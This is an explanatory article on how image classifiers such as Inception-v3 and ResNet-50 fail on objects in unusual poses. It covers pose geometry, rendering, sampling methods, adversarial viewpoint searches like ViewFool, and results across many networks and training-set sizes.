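# Robustness of image classifiers to changes in object pose

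## What is an object's pose, and how is accuracy across poses measured?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and names the main object in it. Most classifiers learn to do this from large collections of labelled photographs, and they are usually right on new photographs of the same sort. They can do much worse when a familiar object is in a position that photographers rarely capture. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) gave Inception-v3, a classifier from Google, computer-generated pictures of a school bus. It labelled the bus correctly when it was upright and seen from the front, but incorrectly when it was upside down. The bus was the same in both pictures, but its pose, meaning its position and orientation relative to the camera, was different.

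Inception-v3 chooses among the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs on which most of the classifiers in this field learned and took their tests. For each label i the network computes a score s_i, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(s_i) / (exp(s_1) + … + exp(s_1000))

The result is 1,000 positive numbers that add up to 1, and the label with the largest number is the classifier's answer. There is no label for "none of these", so even a picture unlike anything in the training data gets one of the 1,000 labels. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the classifier's answer is correct. Inception-v3 reaches 77.45% on ImageNet. Accuracy depends slightly on which labels count as correct, since some categories overlap. Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects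 in unusual poses*, accepted both "table lamp" and "lampshade" for their table lamp because they wanted the score to reflect pose, not the choice between near-synonyms.

### The six numbers of a pose

Six numbers specify the pose of a rigid object. Three are translations, which move the object left or right, up or down, and towards or away from the camera. The other three are angles, called yaw, pitch and roll. Yaw turns a bus as if on a turntable, pitch raises or lowers its front, and roll tips it to one side.

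A 3D model of the bus is a mesh, a list of small triangles whose corners (vertices) are points in space. To turn the bus, the software multiplies every vertex v by three 3×3 matrices, one for each angle:

v' = R_yaw R_pitch R_roll v

It then adds the same translation vector to every vertex. With y as the height, a yaw by the angle θ takes the point (x, y, z) to (x cos θ + z sin θ, y, −x sin θ + z cos θ), so every point keeps its height. The matrix closest to v acts first, and the order changes the result. If the three axes stay fixed in the room, a roll of 90° followed by a yaw of 90° leaves the bus lying on its side, while the same yaw followed by the same roll stands it on end.

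An object's usual (or canonical) pose is the upright orientation and viewpoint in which people normally photograph it. An unusual pose is an orientation that is rare in photographs of that object. Which poses are unusual depends on the object. A truck remains in a usual pose through a full turn about its vertical axis (yaw), which is why Abbas and Deny did not yaw theirs. A plain ball has no unusual orientation.

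### Turning an object and turning a picture

An in-plane rotation turns the object about the line of sight, so its image rotates but no surface appears or disappears. Researchers can test a classifier on this kind of rotation by rotating existing photographs in an editor. An out-of-plane rotation turns the object in depth, which reveals some surfaces and hides others, so editing a single photograph generally cannot reproduce it.

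The geometry of a simple camera shows why. Put the object's centre on the line of sight at distance d, and let z be how far behind that centre a point lies. The point (x, y, z) then lands on the image at

u = k x / (d + z) and w = k y / (d + z),

where k is a constant of the camera. An in-plane rotation mixes x and y and leaves z alone, so every image point simply moves round the middle of the picture by the same angle. After a yaw, on the other hand, the horizontal position becomes

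u' = k (x cos θ + z sin θ) / (d − x sin θ + z cos θ).

The new position depends on the depth z, which a photograph does not record. Even with depth added, a photograph would lack the surfaces that faced away from the camera. Flat surfaces are a partial exception because a fixed warp of the image turns one view of a flat patch into another. *Generalizing Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2025) uses this fact. But a camera that moves 180° around a car from the front ends up facing the back, which no warp of the front view can show.

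Rotating a picture in an image editor turns the background along with the object, so Abbas and Deny distinguish "image rotation", where everything turns, from in-plane rotation, where the object turns against an upright background. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (2022) draws a related distinction between an "image transform", which moves pixels, and an "object transform", which moves the things depicted. The two differ because of camera angle, backgrounds and occlusion (one surface hiding another).

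Two terms describe what a network might ideally do when an object turns. Write x for the image of an object and x_g for the image of the same object after a rotation g. A classifier f is *invariant* if its output stays the same:

f(x_g) = f(x)

An internal representation h, meaning the list of numbers that a network computes on the way to its answer, is *equivariant* if it changes in a regular, predictable way:

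h(x_g) = T_g h(x)

Here the transformation T_g depends on the rotation but not on the image. If one of the numbers in h were the compass heading of the bus, a yaw of 30° would shift that number by 30°. Invariance is the special case in which T_g leaves h unchanged. Klee, Biza and colleagues (2022) note in *Image to Icosahedral Projection for SO(3) Object Reasoning from Single-View Images* that naming an object calls for invariance, since its name is the same at any angle, while estimating its pose calls for equivariance. Both properties hold relative to some set of transformations. *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (2023) illustrates them with turns of 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, but a network could be invariant to those four and still fail at 45°.

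A designer can build the handling of in-plane rotations into a network's arithmetic, because their effect on the pixels is known beforehand. The effect of an out-of-plane rotation can't be computed from the image alone. Howell, Klee and colleagues (2023) state in *Equivariant Single View Pose Prediction Via Induced and Restricted Representations* that the group of 3D rotations has no natural action on a flat image, and that only its in-plane subgroup does. A network that takes single images as input therefore has to learn from examples how objects look from other sides.

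### Why researchers render 3D models

To test the effect of pose alone, researchers use renders, which are images that software computes from a 3D model. Photographs differ in too many other ways. Many photographs of overturned buses, for example, would probably also contain broken glass, rescue crews and bad weather, any of which might affect the classifier's label. In the set-up of Alcorn and colleagues, the mesh, its surface textures, the background, the camera and the lights stay fixed, and only the six pose numbers vary. If the label changes, then something about the change of pose caused it.

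Changing an object's pose also changes how it is lit, because the light stays fixed while the object turns. In the main experiments of Alcorn and colleagues, the light shines straight down, so flipping a bus lights its underside and puts its roof in the shade. A fixed background can also make the scene odd, as when an overturned truck appears above an upright road. Alcorn and colleagues mostly used a plain grey background, the average colour of ImageNet's pixels. Abbas and Deny used the same grey and added two natural backgrounds for each object.

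A render is only useful if the classifier can name the upright object. Alcorn and colleagues bought about 100 3D models and kept the best 30. Inception-v3 scored 83.23% on 36 ordinary upright views of each, somewhat above its score on ImageNet photographs. Abbas and Deny started with roughly 30 objects and kept the 17 that ResNet-50, another common classifier, named correctly in more than 90% of near-upright views. Selecting objects this way makes the comparison clean, but it also partly explains the high upright scores.

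A newer method, *ViewFool* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2022), starts from real objects. The researchers took 100 photographs of an object from different sides and used them to train a neural radiance field, a small network that stores the colour and density at each point in space and can produce images from new viewpoints. They then moved the camera instead of the object, varying the same six kinds of number.

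### Three ways to choose the test poses

Nobody can test every pose, so each experiment needs a rule for choosing which poses to test. The rule has a very large effect on the result.

*Random sampling* estimates the share of all poses that a classifier gets right. Alcorn and colleagues sampled each of the three angles uniformly from 0° to 360° and chose the position at random within the camera's field of view. They rendered each object a million times under each of three lighting settings.

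Drawing each rotation angle uniformly does not produce uniformly distributed orientations, as Xiang and Li (2020) note in *Revisiting the Continuity of Rotation Representations in Neural Networks*. Similarly, if you place the same number of pins along every circle of latitude on a globe, they crowd near the poles, where the circles are smaller. *Approximation to uniform distribution in SO(3)* (2019) corrects for this by weighting the middle one of three successive angles by sin θ, where θ is measured from the pole. In the yaw-pitch-roll scheme, the middle angle is pitch, which is measured from the horizontal, so the factor becomes the cosine of the pitch. With uniform angles, a bus whose length lies along the roll axis points within 30° of straight up or straight down in a third of the samples, compared with about 13% with uniform orientations. Xiang and Li give a simple correct method, which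 is to draw four numbers from a normal distribution and divide each by the square root of the sum of their squares. The result is a unit quaternion, which represents a rotation.

Switching from uniform angles to uniform orientations can multiply a measured accuracy by at most π/2, or about 1.57, so a classifier that is right on 3% of poses under uniform angles would be right on less than 5% under uniform orientations. The rarity of upright poses seems more important for reading such figures. Only about one orientation in 130 leaves an object within 10° of upright, whichever way it faces, so almost every object in a random sample is tilted by more than that.

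*A sweep* turns the object step by step about one axis and measures accuracy at each angle. Abbas and Deny used steps of 2°, or 180 images per turn. With 17 objects, three rotations for each and three backgrounds, they produced 27,540 renders. They treated the 1,683 renders within 10° of the starting pose as the usual poses and compared the rest with them. Coarser grids are also common. *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (2025) renders objects every 30° and shifts the whole grid by 10° to avoid accidental viewpoints, which hide an object's 3D structure, as when a painting is exactly edge-on to the camera. It also drops any object for which fewer than 10% of the renders were classified correctly, so its accuracy figures describe objects that were recognisable from at least some angles.

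*A worst-case search* looks for an adversarial viewpoint, one at which a given model errs. Alcorn and colleagues did this by nudging each pose number up and down, noting which way the probability of a chosen wrong label rose, and taking a small step in that direction, 100 times over. Dong and colleagues searched for a region of bad viewpoints, since a person holding a camera cannot hit one exact pose. Their search led them to a view of a real school bus that ResNet-50 labelled "harmonica", and the classifier was wrong on all 100 video frames they took around that view. ObjectNet, a well-known test set of photographs with objects in uncommon positions, measures performance only on the views it contains, and *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) points out that such fixed sets do not measure the worst case.

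Dong and colleagues tried several of these choices on the same 100 synthetic objects with the same classifier (ResNet-50), and the results varied widely. In the last three rows, only the camera's rotation varies.

| Viewpoints | Share of wrong labels |
|---|---|
| Ordinary views used to reconstruct the objects | 19.28% |
| Random viewpoints | 51.68% |
| Viewpoints drawn from the region found by search | 84% to 90% |
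| The single viewpoint found by search for each object | 94% to 96% |

These figures do not contradict one another, but they cannot be compared directly because a random sample, a sweep and a search measure different things. The last row means that for about 95 objects in 100 the search found a view that the classifier got wrong, and the classifier could still be right on about half of random views. The range of allowed poses also matters. Dong and colleagues kept one of the three angles within 30° of its starting value so that people could still recognise the objects, whereas Alcorn and colleagues allowed every rotation and also let the object shrink into the distance. In Alcorn and colleagues' tests, Inception-v3 scored 83.23% on upright views, but its median accuracy per object on random views was 3.09%. Abbas and Deny found that their networks' accuracy was 6 to 16.5 percentage points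 lower when objects were turned at random about all three axes than when they were turned about one axis at a time.

### Accuracy as an average over poses

The same reasoning explains how a classifier can fail on most poses and still score well on a standard test. Any accuracy figure is an average over the poses in the test set. If a share q of the images show usual poses, then

accuracy = q × (accuracy on usual poses) + (1 − q) × (accuracy on unusual poses).

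A hypothetical classifier is right on 95% of images showing usual poses and 30% of images showing unusual ones. On a test set where 98% of the images show usual poses, it scores 0.98 × 95 + 0.02 × 30 = 93.7%. The same classifier scores 0.10 × 95 + 0.90 × 30 = 36.5% on a test set where only 10% of the images show usual poses.

The score on the first of these invented test sets barely depends on how well a classifier handles unusual poses. A classifier that got every unusual pose wrong would score 93.1%, and one that got every one right would score 95.1%. A difference of two percentage points between classifiers could easily come from something else. Real photograph collections also lean towards usual poses, and even *Every9D-22M* (2026), a varied collection of object videos in 960 categories, has a slight excess of frontal and mildly raised views. To detect pose failures, a researcher therefore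 has to score usual and unusual poses separately, or choose the value of q deliberately and state it.

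## How often do ImageNet classifiers fail on rotated objects?

Alcorn and colleagues made the first large count of classifiers' failures on rotated objects, which they released in 2018 and presented in 2019 at CVPR, a major computer vision conference. Researchers already knew many ways to make a classifier err by altering an image's pixels, sometimes only one. These altered images, called adversarial examples, rarely arise by accident because ordinary events don't change pixels in exactly the way required. Objects can end up in unusual poses without an attacker, however, as when a bus overturns. Alcorn and colleagues had self-driving cars in mind, and they cite a fatal crash in which a Tesla on autopilot failed to recognise a white truck against a bright sky.

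### Thirty objects in random poses

About two thirds of the 30 objects Alcorn and colleagues used were vehicles. The rest were things a car might encounter on a street, such as a traffic light, an umbrella and a German shepherd. The ordinary views showed each object upright in the middle of the picture, at 12 yaw angles and three camera distances. Inception-v3 classified 83.23% of these views correctly, and its accuracy varied little with distance (84.2%, 84.4% and 81.1%). Alcorn and colleagues also matched 56 photographs of real objects with renders in the same pose. The photograph and the render received the same label in only 71.43% of the pairs, but the drop in accuracy on unusual poses was much larger than this mismatch.

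The abstract's statement that networks misclassify 97% of the pose space is the median accuracy on random poses, 3.09%, turned round.

The objects differed widely:

| Object | Correct over random poses |
|---|---|
| Umbrella | 49.88% |
| Street sign | 26.32% |
| Motor scooter | 20.49% |
| German shepherd | 9.61% |
| School bus | 3.48% |
| Minivan | 0.66% |
| Jeep | 0.29% |

Eight of the 30 objects, all road vehicles, scored below 1%. The mean score across all 30 was about 7.1%, more than twice the median, because a few objects scored much higher than the rest.

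The errors also varied widely. Random poses of these 30 objects received 990 of the 1,000 ImageNet labels. A typical object received 240 different wrong labels to which Inception-v3 gave a probability above 0.7. Most errors had lower probabilities. The typical probability was 0.21 for a wrong answer and 0.41 for a right one, so ignoring low-confidence answers would avoid many errors but also lose many correct answers.

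### How much of the drop comes from rotation?

Rotation alone does not explain the fall from 83.23% to 3.09%, because the object's position and distance also changed. In the ordinary views, the object was in the centre at one of three distances. In the random poses, its centre could be anywhere in the frame, so part of a large or nearby object might fall outside the picture. Its depth also varied over 28 units, so it might appear very small. Distance clearly affected accuracy, since the correct answers clustered at depths close to the camera.

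The two figures differ in other ways too. Alcorn and colleagues made the ordinary views with a different rendering program, on a white background and under different lighting. Also, 83.23% is a mean, while 3.09% is a median. The lighting seems to have mattered little, because for a typical object the largest difference in accuracy between any two of the three lighting settings was 2.29 percentage points.

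Two of their other results help to separate the effect of rotation from those of distance and position. In one, they held 15 four-wheeled vehicles at a fixed central position near the camera, with a yaw of 45°, and varied only pitch and roll. Inception-v3 mislabelled all 15 vehicles on 83% of the sampled poses, so its error rate for each vehicle was at least 83%. This covers only one yaw and one depth, but it suggests that rotation alone would account for most of the drop in accuracy for vehicles.

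Alcorn and colleagues also tested balls, which look much the same from every side. They put three soccer balls, a volleyball and a ping-pong ball through the same random procedure, with the same variation in distance and position. The error rates were 4%, 4% and 5% for the soccer balls, 47% for the volleyball and 48% for the ping-pong ball. Many of the wrong labels for the last two were close to correct, such as "golf ball" for the ping-pong ball. Small size and an off-centre position therefore aren't enough by themselves to make Inception-v3 fail. But the soccer ball may be a special case. Its black and white pattern is easy to recognise, and the training photographs may show it in more varied positions than they show a bus. Alcorn and colleagues did not settle which of these explains its low error rate.

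### Changing one number at a time

In a further test, the researchers took 100 poses per object that Inception-v3 had classified correctly in the random sample. They replaced one of the six pose parameters with a random new value 100 times, keeping the other five fixed. The table gives the failure rate for a typical object and the smallest change that typically led to an error.

| Number changed | Failure rate | Smallest harmful change |
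|---|---|---|
| Left–right position | 42% | 2.0 pixels |
| Up–down position | 49% | 4.5 pixels |
| Depth | 81% | 5.4% of the object's area in the picture |
| Yaw | 69% | 10.31° |
| Pitch | 83% | 8.02° |
| Roll | 81% | 9.17° |

Of the three angles, yaw did the least harm. Yaw acts last in the chain of rotations, so changing it never tips over an upright bus, whereas changing pitch or roll can. Changing depth did about as much harm as changing pitch or roll, which confirms that the 3.09% includes a large effect of distance.

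The 8° tilt is the smallest harmful change found among 100 random new values, so it describes the least favourable direction from each starting pose. The starting poses were random poses that the classifier happened to get right, and many probably lay near the edge of a region of correct answers. The result therefore does not mean that an 8° tilt usually defeats the classifier. The true thresholds may still be a little lower than the measured ones, because 100 random angles lie 3.6° apart on average.

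### Do other networks fail on the same poses?

The errors do not appear to be specific to Inception-v3. Alcorn and colleagues took 1,350 poses per object for which Inception-v3 had assigned a wrong label a probability of at least 0.9, and tested them on AlexNet, an older ImageNet classifier, and ResNet-50. The median error rate was 99.9% for AlexNet and 99.4% for ResNet-50.

These figures are less informative than they look. AlexNet was wrong on 99.67% of random poses in the control condition of a retraining experiment in the same paper, so choosing poses that Inception-v3 got wrong could hardly raise AlexNet's error rate. The matching wrong labels are more informative, because they suggest that networks trained on the same photographs make some of the same mistakes. Out of 1,000 possible labels, AlexNet gave exactly the same wrong label as Inception-v3 in 10.1% of cases, and ResNet-50 did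 so in 27.7%.

The test on YOLOv3 has a better control. YOLOv3 is an object detector, which draws a box around each object in a picture and labels it. It learned from MS COCO, a different photograph collection with only 80 categories. Alcorn and colleagues used the 13 objects that it recognized well in ordinary views, with 93.80% accuracy. It correctly labelled 81.03% of the random poses that Inception-v3 had labelled correctly with high confidence, but only 24.50% of the poses that Inception-v3 had mislabelled. The two networks therefore tend to fail on the same poses, although they differ in design, task and training photographs.

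YOLOv3 also scored low on vehicles with MS COCO's coarser labels, which suggests that confusion between similar vehicles doesn't fully explain the low vehicle scores on ImageNet. ImageNet separates minivans, beach wagons, moving vans and several other vehicles, while MS COCO has a single label for trucks. In the per-object results in Alcorn and colleagues' supplement, YOLOv3 was right on only 1.11% of the difficult poses of the moving van, 1.93% of those of the trailer truck, and 4 of 1,350 for the school bus.

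Inception-v3 makes the same kind of error on images of real objects. The researchers filmed a mobile phone, a pair of jeans, a street sign and an umbrella from odd angles. Inception-v3 named all four in their usual poses but mislabelled frames in which the pose was unusual. The researchers also collected 150 photographs from the internet that Inception-v3 had mislabelled, and rendered their 3D models in the same poses. Where the photographed pose looked unusual, Inception-v3 also mislabelled 98.3% of the renders. This is weak evidence that the renders are realistic, because Inception-v3 mislabels most renders in random poses anyway.

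### Average and worst-case accuracy

Random sampling and worst-case search measure two different kinds of accuracy over a set V of allowed poses:

average accuracy = the share of V that the classifier gets right, averaged over objects

worst-case accuracy = the share of objects that the classifier gets right at *every* pose in V

Worst-case accuracy can never be higher than average accuracy, and it can be far lower. Suppose a classifier errs on 1% of the poses of every object. Its average accuracy is 99%, but its worst-case accuracy is 0%. Testing 100 independent random poses per object would reveal no errors for about 37% of the objects (0.99^100). A search finds rare errors faster because it uses each result to choose the next pose to test. It can still miss some, so the true worst-case accuracy may be lower than the measured value.

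Adding poses to V, the set of poses searched, can only lower worst-case accuracy or leave it unchanged, because each added pose is another chance for the classifier to fail. Average accuracy can rise or fall. A worst-case figure therefore means little unless the reader knows which poses V included.

Alcorn and colleagues used a step-by-step search to find poses that would produce particular wrong labels. They targeted 50 wrong labels for each object, all of which had already appeared in random sampling, and started each attempt from the most promising of 300 random poses. The search reached its target in a median of 92% of attempts, compared with 78% for random search, but each success was a single pose of a purchased 3D model.

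### ViewFool's search for a region of bad viewpoints

ViewFool, the method of Dong and colleagues, works on a neural copy of the object (its neural radiance field) and describes a region of bad viewpoints by a probability distribution. Let v be the six numbers that give the camera's position and orientation. Let L(v) be the classifier's loss at v, which is large when the correct label gets a low probability. The method looks for the distribution p that makes the following sum as large as possible:

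average of L(v) under p + λ H(p)

H(p) is the entropy of the distribution, which measures how spread out it is, and λ sets its weight. Without the entropy term, the best distribution would shrink to one point, because an average of losses can never exceed the largest single loss. The entropy term favors a broad region in which most viewpoints produce a high loss.

The search draws each of the six numbers from a normal distribution and uses a squashing function to keep it within its allowed range. In each of 100 rounds, it renders the object from about 50 sampled viewpoints and records the losses. It then adjusts the centres and widths of the distributions to favour viewpoints with higher losses, while the entropy term helps keep them from becoming too narrow. Dong and colleagues avoided computing exact gradients through the renderer because a single 400 by 400 pixel image would have needed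 more than 300 gigabytes of graphics memory.

With λ = 0, the yaw angle had a standard deviation of 4.6°, and ResNet-50 misclassified 92.01% of viewpoints drawn from the distribution. With λ = 0.01, the standard deviation rose to 21.6°, but the error rate fell only to 88.79%. So the viewpoints that cause errors form regions of some width. The method finds one such region at a time, but Dong and colleagues acknowledge that an object may have several.

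The search used 100 synthetic objects and two classifiers. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which passes small filters over the picture. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into patches and relates every patch to every other. The table gives the share of wrong labels when the camera's rotation and position could both vary. The searches used λ = 0.01.

| Viewpoints | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
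|---|---|---|
| Ordinary views | 19.28% | 20.72% |
| Random viewpoints | 53.98% | 47.52% |
| Drawn from the distribution found | 88.79% | 82.14% |
| Centre of the distribution, neural copy | 98% | 92% |
| Centre of the distribution, original 3D model | 91% | 88% |

Dong and colleagues use "real" in the last row to mean renders of the original 3D models, not photographs. The 100 objects came from BlenderKit, an online library of 3D models. Comparing the last two rows shows how much the neural copies distort the result. For ResNet-50, the search found viewpoints that caused errors on the neural copies of 98 of the 100 objects. The error rate was 7 percentage points lower when the original models were rendered from the same viewpoints. When only the camera's position could change, the gap was larger, with an error rate of 67% on the copies and 46% on the originals. Some errors on neural copies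 are therefore caused by blur and other flaws in the copies.

Random viewpoints again roughly separate the effects of rotation and position. When only the rotation varied, ResNet-50 misclassified 51.68% of random views. Letting the camera move as well raised that to only 53.98%. The camera could not move far in this experiment, so changes in position added far fewer errors than in the random poses of Alcorn and colleagues.

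### Physical objects and ImageNet-V

To test the method on physical objects, Dong and colleagues photographed eight with a mobile phone: two warplanes, a pineapple, a school bus, a keyboard, a shoe, an orange and a French loaf. All eight stood on white paper, so the bus and the planes were evidently scale models. They searched for bad viewpoints on the neural copies, then filmed each object from near the viewpoint they had found and took 100 frames from each video.

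As with the bus, ResNet-50 was wrong on every frame of the keyboard, the shoe and one of the planes. It was also wrong on 99% of frames of the loaf, 95% of the pineapple and 81% of the other plane. It was right on every frame of the orange, which, like the soccer balls, has almost no unusual side. The percentages overstate the experiment's precision because neighbouring frames of one video are nearly the same picture. The experiment amounts to eight cases, and the viewpoints fooled ResNet-50 in seven. Four more objects without the white paper (a chair, another keyboard, a street sign and a traffic light) also had adversarial viewpoints.

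Running the search takes about 4.5 hours of computing per object, after 6.5 hours to train the neural copy. To spare others that cost, Dong and colleagues turned the viewpoints they had found against ResNet-50 into a fixed test set, ImageNet-V. It contains 10,000 renders, 100 for each of the 100 objects, all on a white background. They tested 40 classifiers on it and on an equal number of renders from ordinary viewpoints. None reached 50% on ImageNet-V. Dong and colleagues list the exact scores with their code:

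| Classifier | Ordinary viewpoints | ImageNet-V |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 60.55% | 13.47% |
| Inception-v3 | 60.59% | 17.99% |
| ResNet-50 | 78.11% | 23.56% |
| Swin-L | 89.97% | 47.40% |
| MAE ViT-H | 83.67% | 49.85% |

Two large transformers, Swin-L and MAE ViT-H, did best, though the accuracy of each still fell by more than 30 percentage points. Inception-v3 was not used to choose the viewpoints, and its accuracy fell by more than 40 points, so the viewpoints are difficult for other networks too.

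ImageNet-V contains viewpoints chosen for their difficulty, so a score on it does not estimate how often a classifier fails in general. A new search against each of the other 39 classifiers would probably find worse views, so their scores are not quite worst-case either. Small differences between scores are also not very meaningful. ResNet-50 erred on 88.79% of views drawn from the distributions in the main experiment but on 76.44% of ImageNet-V, although Dong and colleagues describe both sets of views as drawn in the same way.

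### Small changes among familiar viewpoints

A classifier can fail on a new viewpoint because its training pictures contained nothing like it, or because the classifier is unstable, so that a slight change flips its answer even among viewpoints it has trained on. Alcorn and colleagues named both possibilities. They found some support for the first when they compared renders that Inception-v3 had mislabelled with the roughly 1,300 ImageNet photographs of the same kind of object. Even the photographs whose AlexNet representations were most similar to those of the renders mostly showed different poses. But researchers cannot cleanly separate the two explanations using a network trained on ImageNet, because nobody controlled the poses in its training photographs.

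In *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) tested classifiers on familiar poses. They rendered about half a million pictures of 3D models in 11 categories, with 40 models in each. They placed the camera at random on all sides of the object and let it tilt in any direction, so an upside-down car was as common in training as an upright one. They also varied the distance and the lights. Every object had the same plain material and background, so neither colour nor scenery could reveal the category. The test pictures used exactly the same ranges of camera and lighting settings as the training pictures.

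ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, correctly classified 75% of new pictures of the object models it had trained on, and a vision transformer correctly classified 58%. Their errors were spread over the whole range of camera positions and tilts, with no clear concentration at upside-down or other unusual views. This is what we would expect if ImageNet classifiers find unusual poses especially hard because those poses are rare in their training photographs.

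The researchers then tested stability by making small changes to the camera settings for pictures that a network had labelled correctly. In each round, the program drew a cluster of nearby settings, kept those for which the network gave the correct label the lowest probability, and centred the next cluster on them. It stayed within the range of settings used in training and stopped at the first error or after 15 rounds.

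For 71% of the pictures that ResNet18 labelled correctly, the search found a small change in the camera settings that caused an error. The average change was 1.83% of the settings' range. The vision transformer's rate was 85%, with an average change of 1.34%. Two networks designed to give the same answer when a picture shifts sideways had lower rates, at 45% and 53%. Small changes in lighting caused ResNet18 to make errors on 42% of the pictures.

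These networks misclassified a quarter of all views, so it is less surprising that many correctly classified views have a misclassified one nearby. The objects' plain, grey-like surfaces also removed cues that help with real objects, and each rate is an average over ten repeats of only 20 pictures each. *In-Distribution Adversarial Attacks on Object Recognition Models Using Gradient-Free Search* (Madan, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the work, reports similar failures near photographs from ImageNet and from Co3D, a collection of object videos. However, the researchers cannot define the training range exactly for photographs, so the rendered pictures are clearer evidence. *Lost in Translation* (2024) gives examples in which two newer networks, DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, change their predictions when a picture shifts by one pixel, without any change in 3D viewpoint.

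Because classifiers are unstable, a search can find errors for most objects without going far from an ordinary view, so a worst-case error rate above 90% is weak evidence that unusual poses are especially difficult. When Dong and colleagues repeated their search with the camera's three angles kept within 45°, 7.5° and 17.5° of a central view, they still found an error for 79 of 100 objects. They found one for 85 when they only turned, shifted, enlarged or cropped the flat picture, without showing the object from a new side. The low average accuracy over random poses is better evidence. Instability produced an average error rate of about 25% in ResNet18 when every viewpoint was equally familiar, although with only 11 categories to choose from, whereas the vehicles of Alcorn and colleagues were misclassified in at least 83% of poses when only pitch and roll changed.

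## Did larger models and more training data close the gap?

The classifiers that Alcorn and colleagues tested in 2018 had learned from at most 1.2 million photographs. By 2022, companies had trained networks on hundreds of millions of images, and in some cases billions. A larger collection contains more overturned buses even if their share of the pictures stays the same, so these networks might cope better with unusual poses. *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) gave an early hint that they do. It placed 614 objects on 867 backgrounds and rotated them within the picture plane. Two ResNets became less sensitive to the rotation as their training sets grew.

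### Thirty-eight networks on 17 objects

Abbas and Deny ran a much broader test in July 2022, with objects turned in depth. They tested 38 networks on ObjectPose, the set of renders from their sweep of 17 objects, such as a fire engine and a rocking chair. The networks had between 22 million and 645 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and were trained on between 1 million and 3.6 billion images.

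Every network did worse on the unusual poses than on the usual ones, by an average of 29.5 percentage points. The largest drop was 45.5 points, and the smallest was 14.5, for the convolutional network Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2.

These drops are much smaller than the fall of about 80 points that Alcorn and colleagues reported, but the test is also easier. The objects in ObjectPose stay near the centre of the picture at a suitable distance and never turn about two axes at once.

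The size of the training set mattered most. Networks trained only on ImageNet had similarly low accuracy on unusual poses. Networks also trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version with about 14 million photographs, did better, and the best networks were trained on 300 million images or more.

However, the benefit of a large training set seems to have depended on having a large network. Two of the 38 networks were trained with the Noisy Student method on Google's JFT-300M collection of 300 million images. The one with 480 million parameters performed best of all, while the one with 66 million did about as well as many networks trained on ImageNet-21k.

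Two other cases show that robustness depends on more than the number of training images. The SWAG networks were trained on 3.6 billion Instagram pictures, twelve times as many as Noisy Student, but did not beat it. Abbas and Deny cite the training procedure as one reason, because Noisy Student's randomly rotated and sheared the pictures, while SWAG's only cropped and flipped them. CLIP, a vision-language model from OpenAI, was trained on 400 million captioned pictures and was not among the leaders either. It classifies an object by comparing the picture with sentences such as "a photo of a forklift" and choosing the best match, and unlike the leaders it had no further training on ImageNet's categories. Adding "flipped" or "upside-down" to the sentences slightly improved its accuracy on unusual poses but lowered it on upright ones.

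Other design choices made little difference. Convolutional networks and transformers had similar trouble, as did networks trained with labels, without labels or with captions. But Abbas and Deny compared already trained networks that differed in several ways at once, so they could not isolate the effect of any single choice. The comparison of the two Noisy Student networks comes closest to doing so.

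The best network still made more errors on some objects than on others. It named the forklift correctly in all 100 combinations of roll and pitch that Abbas and Deny tried. It mistook the hammerhead for a tiger shark when the hammer shape of its head wasn't visible, as a person might. But it also labelled a cannon turned by 90° as a harp or a guillotine. Abbas and Deny judged by eye which errors a person would avoid, and proper comparisons with people came later.

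### Angles and backgrounds

In the out-of-plane rotations, accuracy was lowest when the object had turned by 90°, not when it was fully upside down. Abbas and Deny do not explain this, but a possible reason is that a quarter turn can point a vehicle's underside or roof at the camera, whereas a half turn often restores roughly the usual outline, but inverted. Some views near 90° may also contain too little information for anyone to identify the object, since a jeep seen from directly below, for example, could be almost any car.

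Missing information can't explain most of the drop, though. For most networks, out-of-plane rotations were only slightly harder than in-plane rotations, which keep every visible surface in view. But the best networks handled in-plane rotations clearly better than out-of-plane ones.

The background affected weak and strong networks in opposite ways. Weak networks did better when the object rotated against an upright background than when the whole image rotated. They also lost accuracy when only the background rotated, and most of them lost accuracy when plain grey replaced the background. They evidently used the background, such as a road or a room, as a clue to what the object was, and this clue helped most when the background was upright.

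The strongest networks did better when the whole image was rotated than when only the object was, and better still on unusual poses when there was no background. Abbas and Deny conclude that the mismatch between a tilted object and an upright scene hurts these networks. But rotating the background behind an upright object also creates a mismatch, and this did not reduce their performance. The mismatch may therefore matter only when the object is already hard to recognise.

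The two Noisy Student networks were trained on data that included rotated images, and they were very robust to image rotation. They were less robust when only the object rotated by the same angle and the background stayed fixed. Training on rotated images therefore transferred only partly to rotated objects.

### Two larger tests

ObjectPose includes only 17 objects, so it is unclear how far its results generalise. On videos of real objects, the average drop was just 5.2 points, though those videos include few extreme poses. Two teams at Meta soon built larger sets of renders.

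Ibrahim, Garrido and colleagues (2022), in *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation*, used about 7 million renders of 2,700 objects in 54 categories. ("SoTA" means "state of the art".) They took 11 networks of the 2022 generation, already trained on large image collections, and taught each one the 54 categories from renders with a standard pose, size, position, lighting and background. They did this in two ways, by training only a new final layer and by fine-tuning, which adjusts the whole network. They then tested the networks on new objects, varying one of those five factors at a time. The table gives the average drop in percentage points.

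| What varied | Final layer only | Whole network |
|---|---|---|
| Pose | 42.0 | 50.0 |
| Background | 26.2 | 22.1 |
| Size | 22.7 | 20.2 |
| Position | 5.8 | 6.4 |
| Lighting colour | 2.1 | 3.2 |

Changes in pose hurt accuracy far more than any other change. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that ordinary training already teaches networks to handle changes that simple image editing can imitate, such as a shift or a new tint, whereas a new pose requires moving the object in 3D. They also conclude that fine-tuning hurt robustness. For pose, however, the gap between the standard setting and varied poses grew only because accuracy rose by ten points in the standard setting and by less on varied poses, from about 30% to 33%.

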